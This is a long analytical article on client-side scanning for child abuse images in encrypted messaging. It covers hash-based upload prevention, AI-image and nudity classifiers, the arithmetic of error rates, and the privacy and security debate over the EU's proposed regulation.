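The IWF's proposal for upload prevention, published in October 2025, leaves out every part of Apple's design that leads to a report. The phone checks a file before it enters an encrypted chat. If the file matches a known image, the phone blocks it and takes no further action.

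| | Apple's 2021 proposal | IWF's upload prevention |
|---|---|---|
| What the phone checks | Photos going to iCloud | Files going into an encrypted chat |
| Matches needed before anything happens | About 30 | 1 |
| What happens to a matching file | It uploads as usual | The phone blocks it |
| Who learns of the match | Apple, above the threshold | The sender |
| Human check after a match | Yes | No |
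| Report | To NCMEC | None |

Errors are much less serious if the system blocks matching images without reporting the sender. WhatsApp users were sending 4.5 billion images a day in 2017. At the rate Apple measured, 3 false matches per 100 million images, a system covering all of them would have wrongly blocked about 135 a day worldwide. Being unable to send a holiday photo is a small problem compared with being wrongly reported to the police.

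When upload prevention works without a human check, only the blocked user can notice a bad entry on the list, and they can prove the mistake only by showing the picture to someone. In Apple's system, a reviewer who saw a cartoon where an abuse image should be would have known that something had gone wrong. Blocking a picture also unavoidably reveals to the sender that it is on the list, which Apple's design took pains to hide.

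The IWF points out that apps already check files for malware before encrypting them. This is good evidence that a similar check for known abuse images is technically feasible, but weaker evidence that it would keep working, because people sending those images want the check to fail, while users generally want malware checks to succeed.

Opponents say that upload prevention is client-side scanning under a friendlier name, heise online's *Missing Link* reports. The mechanism is the same, but much of the hostility to client-side scanning concerns reporting, which upload prevention leaves out. Dennis-Kenji Kipker, a German professor of information law, told heise online that the method misses new content and doesn't involve law enforcement. The IWF has in effect given up identifying offenders to make blocking more acceptable. That may be a good trade for a survivor whose pictures have circulated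 for fifteen years, but it doesn't help a child who is still being abused and whom an investigation might have found.

### Trials and deployment

The IWF had helped test the idea before publishing the 2025 proposal. The UK government's *Government funds new tech in the fight against online child abuse* announced five winners of a £555,000 competition for tools that could find abuse images in encrypted services. One winning team consisted of Cyan Forensics (now Cyacomb), the moderation company Crisp, the University of Edinburgh and the IWF.

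The IWF tested the team's tool in a closed environment that simulated a private messaging platform. The IWF's *Our role in the Safety Tech Challenge* reports that the trial showed software could stop known images before upload, though services would need other measures as well. The account gives no detection or error rates. The trial therefore supports the claim that upload prevention can work, but it provides little evidence of how well it would work on a few billion phones, many of them old and cheap.

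The government also commissioned an outside evaluation from REPHRAIN, a British research centre on privacy and online harm. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating CSAM Prevention & Detection Tools*, by Peersman, May-Chahal and colleagues, describes the process. The teams had five months to build their prototypes. The evaluators read progress reports, interviewed the developers and recorded which safeguards each tool had. They asked how realistic the test images were, whether the tools worked on a poor connection, and what a user could do about a wrongful block. They neither endorsed nor rejected any of the tools, so the evaluation does not prove that any of them works.

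*A well-executed exercise in snake oil evaluation* (Bentham's Gaze, 2023) harshly criticized the competition but was kinder to the evaluators. It noted that four of the five projects appeared to rely on client-side scanning, and that Cyacomb later received another £129,500.

No major encrypted messenger has announced that it checks private pictures on users' phones against a list of abuse images. British rules are unlikely to change this soon. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, said in November 2026 that it had no power to regulate devices (Martin, 2026, *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules*). Ofcom can order a company to use accredited detection software, but it has not announced any accredited tools.

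### Fact-checked pictures on WhatsApp

Matching could also slow the spread of deceptive pictures, and researchers can lawfully collect a sample of these pictures and measure the effect. *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020) does this for Brazil's 2018 and India's 2019 elections.

Researchers searched Facebook and Google for public links to join WhatsApp groups, and collected the images posted in the political groups from two months before each election to a month after it. They also collected images from fact-checking websites, with the date of each check. They then used PDQ to find the fact-checked images in the WhatsApp groups, confirmed the matches by eye, and counted how many times people had posted each false image before and after its first fact-check.

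| | Brazil | India |
|---|---|---|
| Public groups | 414 | 4,250 |
| Images posted, including repeats | 34,109 | About 810,000 |
| Different false images found | 135 | 205 |
| Posts of those images | 2,209 | 2,944 |
| Share of those posts made after the first fact-check | 40.7% | 82.2% |

If WhatsApp had blocked each image from the moment of its first fact-check, it could have prevented about 900 posts in Brazil and 2,400 in India, a large fraction of the posts of these images. These figures don't measure how much matching could reduce misinformation overall, because they exclude false images that no fact-checker examined. Fact-checkers also tend to choose images that are already popular, which probably circulate longer than most.

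The Indian figure depends heavily on one image, which people posted 1,089 times after the fact-check. Without it, the share drops to 71.7%, which is still high. The samples also came from public political groups, and sharing in family chats may differ.

Reis and colleagues proposed that WhatsApp include hashes of debunked images in its app. The sender's phone would check each picture before encryption, and the recipient's phone would check it again after decryption. If a picture matched, WhatsApp could show a warning with a link to the fact-check, or refuse to forward the picture. The researchers suggested storing the hashes in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that can quickly tell whether an item is probably on a list. But an ordinary Bloom filter matches only identical hashes, so this would lose much of PDQ's ability to catch altered copies.

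They also suggested that Facebook could keep statistics on matches and on users who repeatedly send debunked images. The statistics would restore some ability to measure misinformation. Records of repeat senders would be a much bigger step, because the company would learn what particular people had sent in private.

Warnings seem a better choice than blocking for this material. Old photographs with false captions are among the most common kinds of visual misinformation. A real photograph of a 2015 flood might go on the list because people were passing it off as last week's, and blocking it would also stop someone from sending it with the right date. A warning that linked to the fact-check would only annoy that person. Reis and colleagues left the choice to WhatsApp, and noted that researchers disagree about whether labels can backfire.

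### Hashes made by victims

Victims of intimate image abuse can supply hashes themselves. StopNCII, a service run by the British charity SWGfL, lets adults select intimate pictures of themselves on their own phone or computer, which computes the hashes and sends only those to the service. SWGfL says participating platforms can then look for matches. According to Ofcom, the service also accepts AI-generated deepfakes. Children in Britain have a separate service, Report Remove, through which the IWF can assess a picture and add it to its own list.

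StopNCII lets victims submit a hash without sending the picture itself to a stranger, so nobody has checked what the hash represents. Somebody could submit the hash of a newspaper photograph, or of a lawful picture they dislike. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal Content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* distinguishes "verified" hashes, which come from images that somebody has determined to show intimate image abuse, from unverified ones. Ofcom's *Draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* lists unverified hashes among the factors platforms should consider when deciding how many matches their moderators need to look at.

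In May 2026 Ofcom decided to recommend that certain services match uploads against a database at least as good as StopNCII's (*Statement*, 2026). The recommendation covers publicly shared content. Extending it to encrypted chats would be difficult even if everyone agreed to on-device scanning, because a moderator couldn't look at the matching picture. The app would have to block pictures based only on an anonymous submission, or someone would have to verify the hashes in advance by viewing the original pictures, and StopNCII is bearable to use because people don't have to show those pictures to anyone.

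A victim also needs a copy of the picture before she can submit its hash. If boys at her school are passing a generated image around a closed group, she may know about it only from a friend's description. Submitting a hash of the ordinary photograph they started from probably wouldn't help, because the altered picture will often look too different to match. If they generate another image, she has to get a copy of that one and submit its hash too.

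### How long a new image stays off the list

A phone can recognise a new image only after somebody has found it, reviewers have verified it and the updated list has reached the phone. Tiplines can help people find political fakes sooner.

Hotlines don't appear to have published figures for how long it takes to add a generated image to a list. The closest measurement, by Reis and colleagues, counts posts instead of days. About 59% of the posts in Brazil and about 18% in India came before the first fact-check, when no list could have contained the image. For generated images that stay within a few private chats, a list would probably miss a much larger share of posts than in either country, since those images may never be checked.

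Even when a list includes the hash of a generated picture, that hash matches only the picture and close copies of it. Another picture of the same scene from the same model has a different arrangement of light and dark, so its hash usually doesn't match.

Timing matters even more for political images. If the fake photograph of the mayor in handcuffs goes out on the evening before an election, a hash that reaches phones two days later will stop only the copies sent after the election.

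## Judging images that no list contains

If a picture is on no list, software has to examine the picture itself. It can look for a record of the tool that made the picture, or estimate whether an AI model generated it or whether it shows nudity or abuse. Phones can already do some of this without showing the picture to a company.

### Records of how a picture was made

Some cameras, editing programs and image generators attach provenance marks to the pictures they produce. Under C2PA (the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity), the main standard for signed metadata, the camera or program adds a small record called a manifest to the image file. The manifest can list the picture's creation time, the software used and any later edits. It also contains the signer's digital signature and an ordinary, rather than perceptual, hash of the image.

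To check a picture, an app computes the hash of the file it received and compares it with the hash in the manifest. If they match, nobody has altered the image since it was signed. The app then checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates back to an organisation it already trusts.

Messaging apps tend to break the provenance record attached to a photo. They usually shrink and recompress the photo to save data, which changes its pixels so that the hash no longer matches, and they often drop the metadata altogether. Sending the original as a file attachment usually keeps the record intact, but few people send photos that way. A screenshot is a new image and carries no record.

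Hidden watermarks, such as Google's SynthID, are more durable. They change the pixels by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that detection software can recognise. Because the pattern is part of the picture, it can survive some recompression and sometimes a screenshot.

A picture made with a local model need not carry either mark, because the program that runs the model normally adds them, and a person who generates pictures at home chooses that program. A company's website might mark every picture its model generates while a downloaded copy of the same model marks none. A missing mark is therefore evidence of almost nothing, though a valid one is good evidence of where a picture came from.

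### Checking a picture's origin on the phone

Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues (2026), in *Origin Lens*, describe an open-source iPhone app that lets people check a picture's origin for themselves. It combines four checks:

| Check | Where it happens | Confidence in a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Valid C2PA manifest | On the phone | High |
| Metadata left by an image generator | On the phone | Medium |
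| Hidden watermark such as SynthID | At an outside service | Medium |
| Reverse image search | At outside services, if the user opts in | Low |

The app shows the result as a colour. Green means a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and purple means that the manifest or metadata points to an AI generator. Red means that the hash doesn't match or the certificate chain is broken. Orange means that the picture has no manifest, the certificate has expired, or the app can't read the file.

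On an iPhone 15 Pro, the app checked the manifest of a 12-megapixel picture in under half a second. This shows that phones are fast enough for the cryptography. Loth and colleagues did not measure how often the app would give a useful answer about pictures from a real group chat.

A resident who receives the fake photograph of the mayor on WhatsApp might open it in the checking app. The local model added no manifest, and any metadata naming the model was probably lost in transit. The app would also look for a SynthID watermark, which an open-weight model from another developer wouldn't normally add. The app would show orange, as it would for most genuine holiday photos sent through the same chat.

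The watermark check also reduces privacy, because it automatically sends the picture to an outside service whenever the app finds no manifest. Most pictures from chats have no manifest, so most checks would send a private picture off the phone, even though the cryptographic part of the app doesn't need a network connection. Someone who opened a suspected abuse image in the app would also be sending it to that service.

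### Detecting generated pictures

If a picture has no mark, a classifier can still look in its pixels for signs that it was generated. A classifier is a model that scores how likely each picture is to belong to a category. Developers show it many labelled examples and adjust its parameters until pictures in the category tend to score high and others low. They choose a threshold, and the software flags every picture that scores above it.

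An AI-image detector is a classifier trained on real photographs and generated pictures. Many detectors rely on faint regularities that generators leave in a picture's fine texture. Compression removes much of this texture, because people hardly notice the loss, and adds its own patterns to both real and generated pictures. A detector can therefore do well on original files and much worse on the same pictures after a messaging app has processed them. A useful test would send the pictures through each app, score the files that arrive, and repeat this whenever the app changes its compression.

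Detectors also struggle with images from new generators that were not in their training data. Loth and colleagues list this as a limitation of their type of detection and leave a classifier that examines pixels to future work. People are an unreliable substitute for detectors. Loth and colleagues cite their earlier study, in which fatigue cut people's ability to detect fake content by 10.2 percentage points.

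How likely a flag is to be correct also depends on which pictures people check. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 pictures in a group chat are generated, and that a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. If it checked all 1,000, it would flag 40 generated pictures and about 48 real ones. If people checked only pictures they already doubted, and half of those were generated, it would flag 400 generated pictures and 25 real ones for every 1,000 checked. The detector is therefore much more useful for checking pictures that people already doubt than for automatically labelling every picture.

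Even a perfect detector of generated images could not determine whether a picture is being misused. Many generated pictures are harmless, such as birthday cards, while deceptive pictures are often old photographs with false captions. Wrongly flagging a genuine photograph of a politician taking a bribe could also help him dismiss it. With child abuse images, a false "generated" result could lead police to stop looking for a real child, so they should treat a detector's result only as a hint.

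### Nudity warnings

Apple and Google already run nudity classifiers on phones. Apple's Communication Safety is on by default for users under 18. If a child receives a picture that the classifier flags, the phone blurs it and shows a warning. The child can then leave the conversation, block the sender, message a trusted adult or look at the picture anyway. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 needs it to see the picture. The check also runs before a child sends a picture, and the phone suggests showing it to a parent first.

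The classifier runs on the phone, so it can work alongside end-to-end encryption. Apple receives neither the picture nor any sign that the classifier flagged it. Since iOS 27, a child can choose to report the sender when the phone detects nudity in iMessage or a FaceTime video call. Apple then receives the picture for review and may pass the report to the police. Because the child must choose to report, a false alarm alone never exposes a family photo.

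Google Messages has a similar warning, which is on by default for teenagers. Adults can turn on such warnings on both systems. Google says it receives neither the flagged pictures nor the results, and admits the software sometimes flags innocent pictures and misses nude ones. According to Google's *Understanding Android System SafetyCore*, the component that classifies pictures runs only when an app requests it, and people can verify Google's claims about it using public logs.

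| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Where the check runs | Messages, AirDrop, FaceTime, shared albums and some other apps | Google Messages |
| What it looks for | Nudity and, since iOS 27, gore and violence | Nudity |
| What the company receives automatically | Nothing | Nothing |

Apple provides a toolkit that lets other developers build its classifier into their apps. But the warnings cover only part of the problem. Google's warnings don't check pictures in WhatsApp, where boys in the Spanish case shared fake nudes of their classmates. A boy who wants to see such a picture can dismiss the warning, and the girl it depicts never learns that the phone flagged it. Since no results leave the phones, nobody can count the flags.

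The classifier looks for nudity, so it may flag a baby in the bath, a couple's private photo and a fake nude of a classmate. Failing to distinguish between them is a serious problem if the flag goes to the police, but hardly matters if the phone only asks a child whether to look.

*Myth Busting & Facts on the Proposed Regulation on Child Sexual Abuse* (2025), by the child-rights coalition ECLAG, describes Apple as already flagging CSAM and grooming conversations in its messaging app. Apple says the feature detects nudity, gore and violence in pictures and videos. This is good evidence that phones can run a classifier privately, but not that a classifier can recognise a crime.

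### Published error rates

To recognise abuse, a classifier has to judge whether the person shown is a child and whether the picture is sexual. Developers train such classifiers on confirmed abuse images, adult pornography and ordinary pictures. Few people can lawfully hold the abuse images, so independent tests of the classifiers are scarce.

*Detecting sexually explicit content* (2024), by researchers at NASK, a Polish research institute, is a partial exception. The researchers tested several methods on pictures submitted through an online tool for reporting illicit content. One method judged the whole picture, one first located the people in it, and one looked for private body parts. The whole-picture method was the most accurate, at 90.17%, after the researchers added more neutral pictures and adult pornography to its training set.

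Accuracy is the share of all pictures that the classifier sorted correctly, so it doesn't separate missed pictures from false alarms. The task was to recognise sexually explicit pictures, which is only one part of recognising child abuse. Pictures sent to a hotline are also very different from the ones people send their relatives.

Prosecutors in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia have tested classifiers on material that police seized from suspects. Wilde (2026) reports in *Chat control proposes one law for two problems* that their research systems wrongly flagged 5–7% of innocent pictures, including pictures of flowers. A classifier learns whatever features happened to separate the groups in its training pictures, and some of these features are unrelated to abuse.

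Classifiers can be tuned for a false alarm rate below 5–7%. The prosecutors tuned theirs to miss as little as possible, because an officer searching a seized computer would rather look at some harmless pictures than overlook a victim. A company that scanned everyone's pictures would choose a much higher threshold, which would cause fewer false alarms but miss more abuse.

Companies that have scanned unencrypted messages for years could in principle supply better figures. But in 2023 the European Commission, which must report on this scanning, found that the information companies had given it varied and wasn't always comparable. Its 2025 report still called the data insufficient to judge whether the scanning was proportionate, according to Breyer's *Chat control evaluation report*. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the scanning, so his reading is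 likely to be critical.

### A billion pictures

The classifier's error rate matters so much because almost all the pictures people send are innocent. Suppose a service checks a billion pictures, of which 1,000 show child abuse, and its classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 900 abuse pictures and about a million innocent ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be right.

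In general, if a share $p$ of the pictures is abusive, and the classifier catches a share $r$ of those and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, its precision is

$$\text{precision}=\frac{p\,r}{p\,r+(1-p)\,f}$$

When abuse is this rare, the false-positive rate determines almost everything:

| False-positive rate | Innocent pictures flagged | Abuse pictures flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
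| 5% | 50 million | 900 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 1% | 10 million | 900 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 900 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 900 | Nearly half |

The table makes the stricter settings look better than they would be, because it assumes that the classifier catches 90% of abuse at every setting. In practice, raising the threshold to avoid false alarms would also lower that share, perhaps by a lot.

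Nobody knows how common abuse pictures are in encrypted chats, and the assumption of one in a million may be far off. If they were a hundred times more common than that, about 11 out of every 12 pictures flagged by the classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate would still be false alarms.

Using two classifiers and flagging only the pictures that both classify as abuse would reduce false flags. If each had the original error rates and their errors were unrelated, together they would catch 81% of the abuse pictures and wrongly flag one innocent picture in a million. But their errors would be related, since both are likely to misclassify the same bath photos, so the reduction in false flags would be smaller.

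### Reviewers

Supporters of detection propose that people check flagged pictures before any are sent to the police. Whether this is feasible depends on the false-positive rate and the number of pictures. If each check takes 30 seconds and the service handles 4.5 billion pictures a day, as WhatsApp did in 2017, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would require about 4,700 people working eight-hour days just to check the false flags. A rate of one in a million would require about five.

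At the higher rate, reviewers would also see more than a thousand innocent pictures for each abusive one, and people looking for something that rare tend to miss it. On an encrypted service, a reviewer can check a picture only if the phone sends out a readable copy. Review can therefore spare an innocent person a police investigation, but a stranger still sees their private photo.

An average error rate would not show how unevenly the mistakes are spread. Teenagers, parents of small children, and couples who send each other intimate pictures would be affected far more than most users, while someone who sends mostly memes might never be affected.

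Even correct flags can point to innocent people. Wilde reports that prosecutors in North Rhine-Westphalia rejected about 2,300 possible cases in 2024 because they concluded that somebody had hijacked the suspects' social media accounts to post abuse material. The software had found real abuse images, but a prosecutor had to read each case to discover that the account's owner wasn't responsible. The unit has 13 prosecutors, who completed nearly 15,000 investigations in 2025.

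### Warnings, blocks and reports

How many errors people will put up with depends on what the phone does with a flag. If a service wrongly flags 0.1% of pictures, someone who sends and receives 20 a day will have one wrongly flagged about every seven weeks. If each flag produces a warning, they have to dismiss the mistaken ones, but if each flag produces a report, about seven of their innocent pictures go to a reviewer every year.

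A block falls between the two. As with known images, a mistaken block is usually a minor nuisance, but contesting it means showing somebody the picture, which may be worse than the block if the picture is intimate. Blocking everything that looks like nudity would also stop adults from sending each other lawful pictures, even if the classifier never made a mistake. This objection is much weaker for children's phones, and the IWF backs a British plan to require nudity detection and blocking on them.

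The current designs fit fairly well with what classifiers can do. Warnings on children's phones can work at error rates that would make reporting unworkable, and children who want help can still ask for it. But warnings do nothing to identify an offender who doesn't want help.

### The scientists' letters

The dispute over error rates has become most public in the European Union, where lawmakers have been negotiating a regulation on child sexual abuse since 2022. Scientists have written several open letters about it. By September 2025, when the draft would have required messaging services to scan pictures and links even in encrypted chats, over 500 had signed, according to TechRadar's *It's just smoke and mirrors* (2025). They wrote that even the best detectors would produce unacceptably many false positives and false negatives when used on hundreds of millions of people. They also saw no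 evidence that AI could reliably distinguish new abuse images from other private pictures, such as those teenagers send each other consensually, according to Help Net Security's *Nearly 500 researchers urge EU to rethink controversial CSAM scanning proposal*.

Better image recognition wouldn't solve the problem in that example, because the same picture might be a private message between two 16-year-olds or part of an adult's blackmail, and the image alone doesn't show which.

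In November 2025, 18 experts welcomed a new draft that made scanning voluntary, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity Experts*. But they objected that companies could still search for new abuse material and analyse text and video, tasks for which they considered current AI far too imprecise.

The latest letter, *Concerns of scientists and researchers Regarding the Proposed Detection Measures* (2026), had 594 signatories on 1 December. It came after the presidency of the EU's Council, where the member states negotiate, revived the idea of scanning. The signatories see no sign that anyone can yet build a reliable system for finding new material with error rates "below a few percent", and they warn that scanning would expose the private information of millions of innocent people. According to the Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026),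 the presidency was expected to discuss the proposal on 8 December.

### The child-protection groups' replies

The most detailed reply is to the scientists' 2023 letter, but most of it also applies to their later ones. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Claims by academic group calling for EU to abandon CSAM-blocking policies* complains that the scientists demanded an "acceptable" number of errors without giving the number. It argues that if they meant zero, airport scanners and speed guns would fail too. It also notes that they predicted millions of errors a day without citing a source.

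This is a fair complaint. "A few percent" is a reasonable description of the German research systems, but nobody would scan a messaging service at that setting. The scientists would have a stronger case if they named one error rate they could accept for a warning and another for a report.

ECLAG makes the comparison with speed cameras too, and points out that societies accept the cameras' mistakes because the cameras save lives. The comparison leaves out how common speeding is. If 5% of drivers speed, and a camera catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about 98% of its flags are right. With the same error rates, more than 99.9% of the abuse classifier's flags were wrong. A driver can also contest a speeding ticket without handing over an intimate photograph, which someone wrongly flagged by the classifier might have to do.

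The Canadian Centre's better argument is that critics made similar predictions about PhotoDNA, and the large number of false alarms they expected never came. In a letter supporting the EU law, ECPAT (2023), a network of organisations against child sexual exploitation, put PhotoDNA's error rate at about 1 in 50 billion. But PhotoDNA only finds copies of known images, so its record is little evidence of how well software can judge a picture nobody has reviewed.

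ECLAG's main answer on new images is that companies can set the threshold extremely high, and that people and a planned EU centre would then remove the remaining errors before the police saw them. This would work, and it would protect innocent users, but it would not protect the children in pictures that score just below the threshold. ECLAG itself describes precision and the share of abuse caught as a trade-off, but then presents very high precision as a way to protect all abused children.

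In *Separating fact from fiction*, Sexton (2026), the IWF's technology chief, compares detection to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, where each layer covers holes in the others. Layers help, but they can't reduce both missed images and false alarms at once. Letting any single layer raise a flag means fewer misses but more false alarms, while requiring every layer to agree has the opposite effect. Sexton accepts that people need a way to challenge mistakes.

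### Measuring what a classifier misses

Neither the December letter nor the replies from ECLAG and Sexton give the share of new abuse pictures that a classifier still catches when it wrongly flags only about one private picture in a million. That figure would do most to settle the argument.

The false-positive rate would be hard to measure. To be reasonably confident that it is below one in a million, testers would need to run about 3 million innocent pictures without a single false flag. The pictures would have to resemble what people actually send, including bath photos and intimate pictures, which are hard to collect. Ofcom's *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026) acknowledges that detection tools would mostly encounter innocent content and that a test set should ideally reflect this.

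Wilde goes further and argues that nobody can establish the accuracy of a search for new material in advance, even in principle. Testers can check a search for known images against the correct answers, but nobody can assemble a representative sample of pictures that nobody has identified. The argument seems half right, because once a system is running, reviewers can look at its flags and work out how many are wrong, but they can't see the abuse it missed.

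A hotline could partly estimate a classifier's error rate by training it on images verified before a certain date and testing it on images found later. The test would leave out images the hotline never found, and its results would go out of date as image generators changed. Wilde proposes that anyone who wants to order a search for new material should first have to register a plan for measuring its errors. This is a sensible minimum, and it would force supporters of such searches to say which errors they can measure.

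The scientists would prefer to scan only suspects whom a judicial authority has identified, which is also the European Parliament's position. This would make the classifier's flags much more reliable, even with the same software. If one in 100 of a suspect's pictures showed abuse, about 90% of the pictures flagged by the classifier from the illustration would show abuse.

The police need a suspect before they can begin a targeted search. ECLAG cites a study in which 83% of 11- to 17-year-olds who had been sexually assaulted by a peer had told nobody. When neither the child nor anyone in the chat comes forward, that search may never begin.

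## The security and privacy costs of client-side scanning

Scanning every phone would let an investigation begin without a suspect, which supporters of client-side scanning see as its main advantage and many security researchers see as its main problem. In October 2021, two months after Apple announced its scanning plan for iCloud Photos, fourteen of those researchers argued in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021) that no version of the technology would give the police much help without endangering law-abiding people. They included Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, who helped invent the public-key cryptography that encrypted apps rely on.

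The most detailed reply is *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), by two officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ. Ian Levy was technical director of its National Cyber Security Centre, which protects British networks, and Crispin Robinson was GCHQ's technical director for cryptanalysis. They concluded that scanning on the device could be safe in many situations. They did not present the paper as government policy.

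Abelson and colleagues say their analysis holds whether the system notifies the police, a parent or only the user, but this is true for only some of their objections.

### A search of everybody's phone

Abelson and colleagues argue that end-to-end encryption means little if software has already searched the message on someone else's behalf. Because the software would search everyone's messages without a warrant or grounds for suspicion, they regard client-side scanning as bulk interception and think any country that bans bulk interception should also ban client-side scanning.

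The 2021 paper "Bugs in Our Pockets" argues that client-side scanning would weaken a financial limit on surveillance. An American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, which gives the police a good reason to choose their targets carefully. With a scanner on every phone, one more search would cost almost nothing. A small change to the software could also extend the search from outgoing messages to notes and photographs the owner never sent, which earlier plans to weaken encryption would not have exposed.

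Supporters reply that searching on the phone protects privacy. *When PETs misbehave* (2023), an academic analysis of privacy technologies, describes the appeal of having phones do the checking, which appears to avoid a mass flow of data from citizens to the police. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection compares scanning to a smoke alarm and stresses that it would check only files leaving the phone. Levy and Robinson cite an ECPAT survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, in which over 75% thought detecting child abuse on a platform was at least as important as their own privacy.

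The survey shows that people care about detection, but its general question about priorities is weak evidence that they would accept a scanner on their own phone. Comparing a scanner to a smoke alarm makes sense if the scanner only warns the phone's owner, but not if it reports the owner, because a smoke alarm doesn't report the people in the house to the police.

Client-side scanning can fairly be called "interception" when the system sends matches to a company, because somebody then looks at what a person tried to send in private, but the word is strained if the system blocks a file and keeps no record. Abelson and colleagues would answer that people who know their phone checks their pictures may still censor themselves. That is plausible, though the effect is probably much smaller when nobody else finds out about a match.

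### Who controls the list

Users can't check a list of abuse images themselves, because a hash doesn't show what the picture depicts and publishing the pictures would be a crime. Abelson and colleagues worry that a government could order a company to add other pictures, such as a religious leader's portrait or a photograph of a protest, or that a bribed or threatened insider could add them. Phones would then search for those pictures too.

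Apple's safeguard was to accept a hash only if organisations under at least two governments supplied it. Abelson and colleagues asked what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. They also doubted that Apple would resist pressure from governments, since it had moved its Chinese users' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company and removed an opposition voting app from its Russian store.

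Levy and Robinson think the problem has a fairly simple technical solution. The child-protection charities would agree on one list and publish a fingerprint of it, for example by hashing the entries, then hashing the results in pairs until one value remains. For a list of four entries, $x_1$ to $x_4$, and an ordinary hash function $H$, the fingerprint is

$$R=H\big(H(H(x_1),H(x_2)),\;H(H(x_3),H(x_4))\big)$$

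$R$ is computed from the whole list, so adding, removing or changing any entry changes it. The scanner would reject any list that gave a value other than the published one, and independent auditors would examine the pictures used to make the published list.

The fingerprint would prove that everyone has the same list, which rules out a special list for one dissident or one country. Auditors would still have to check that the list contains only abuse images, because the fingerprint can't prove that. Levy and Robinson accept that the law currently hinders such audits and that the public would still have to trust the charities to some extent. They also advise assuming that at least one person who helps manage these databases has a sexual interest in children, and such a person might want to remove entries.

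Auditors would have to inspect the matching program as well as the list. The Internet Society's *Preemptive Monitoring in End-to-end Encrypted Services* (2024) cites British researchers who showed that a scanner of this kind could secretly carry out facial recognition.

In response to the worry that scanning will be extended to other material, the Canadian Centre notes that critics said the same about PhotoDNA about 15 years earlier, and asks where the allegations of abuse are. This is decent evidence that the charities have behaved well. It is weaker evidence about encrypted apps, because the services that used PhotoDNA could already read their users' messages, so a government looking for dissidents could simply demand the messages. On an encrypted app, the scanner might be the only way to see what users send, so governments would put much more pressure on the people who run it.

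Scanning is more likely to be extended to other kinds of abuse than to politics, and some of this has already happened openly. A compromise text that Hungary proposed in the EU in September 2024 limited compulsory detection to known images. But it required companies to develop tools to detect new images and grooming, and the Commission to evaluate those tools after five years, according to the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on 9 September Text*. Abelson and colleagues predicted in 2021 that courts might require scanners to block intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom's 2026 recommendation on matching those images covers only public posts, but it also extends matching to another kind of abuse, and most people would probably welcome it.

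Political pressure has also worked against scanning. By late November 2026, EU negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted content from the proposed law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

### More code and more updates

Phones are fairly secure partly because they keep apps apart, so a flaw in one app doesn't expose another's data. A scanner adds code that has to handle files from strangers and a channel that regularly delivers new lists of material to detect, and attackers could exploit either. Abelson and colleagues think the danger is greatest if the scanner is part of the phone's operating system, where it could have the same powers as police spyware.

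From 2009, China required a program called Green Dam on all PCs sold in the country. It was officially a pornography filter, but it also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement, and reported them to the authorities. Its code was so poor that any website a user visited could take over the computer. Russian attackers got into American government agencies by tampering with updates to software from the company SolarWinds. French and Dutch police used the same method for a better purpose when they sent a doctored update to EncroChat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers.

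Levy and Robinson reply that an app's own developers would write the scanner, review it and update it like the rest of the app. They dismiss the idea that governments would insert their own code, and point out that antivirus programs already have deeper access to people's devices. The Canadian Centre goes further, saying there is no technical connection between scanning and giving someone access to a device.

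The Canadian Centre's claim is too strong, since any code that processes strangers' files can contain a flaw that lets an attacker in, as Levy and Robinson accept. They argue more convincingly that a messaging app already opens and resizes pictures from strangers, so comparing a hash with a list adds little risk. Green Dam is weak evidence against a scanner that WhatsApp's engineers would build, because it was a badly written program that had access to the whole computer.

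The objection is stronger for a small app whose few developers would have to build private matching themselves. The IWF's *How Upload Prevention Protects Children Online* (2025) calls for British legislation covering private messaging platforms in general, which would presumably include such apps. Many Android phones also no longer receive security updates, so flaws in a scanner on them might never be fixed.

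The British government's competition produced the closest thing to test cases. GCHQ helped pay for the five prototypes, according to Anderson's *Bugs still considered harmful*. The Internet Society reports that none of them met the nine criteria that the REPHRAIN evaluators had set. The teams had only five months, so their failure is not good evidence of what a large company could build, but it does undercut ministers who spoke as if the tools were ready.

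### Exposure and false accusation

If a classifier reported what it flagged, most of the pictures exposed to reviewers would belong to innocent people, some of whom might become suspects. Alerts sent to relatives can also do harm. Abelson and colleagues give the example of a nudity alert that reveals to parents that their child is gay before the child is ready to tell them.

Later in 2022, Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security engineer who co-wrote *Bugs in our Pockets*, answered Levy and Robinson in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* He cited Operation Ore, a British police investigation of people whose credit cards had paid for abuse images. Many of them were victims of card fraud, and Anderson (2022) writes that courts wrongly convicted a number of them and that at least one innocent man killed himself. The case shows how badly things can go when police treat a database match as proof,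 but the investigation relied on payment records, so it doesn't show that image scanning produces false accusations.

Levy and Robinson reply that no match would go straight to the police. Today a moderator at the company usually looks first, then NCMEC, then the national police agency. Even if somebody at NCMEC corrupted the list, the company's moderator would see a harmless picture and stop the report. They admit that a few companies skip the moderator's review. The Canadian Centre adds that people can also set off fire alarms maliciously, and societies punish them instead of abolishing fire departments.

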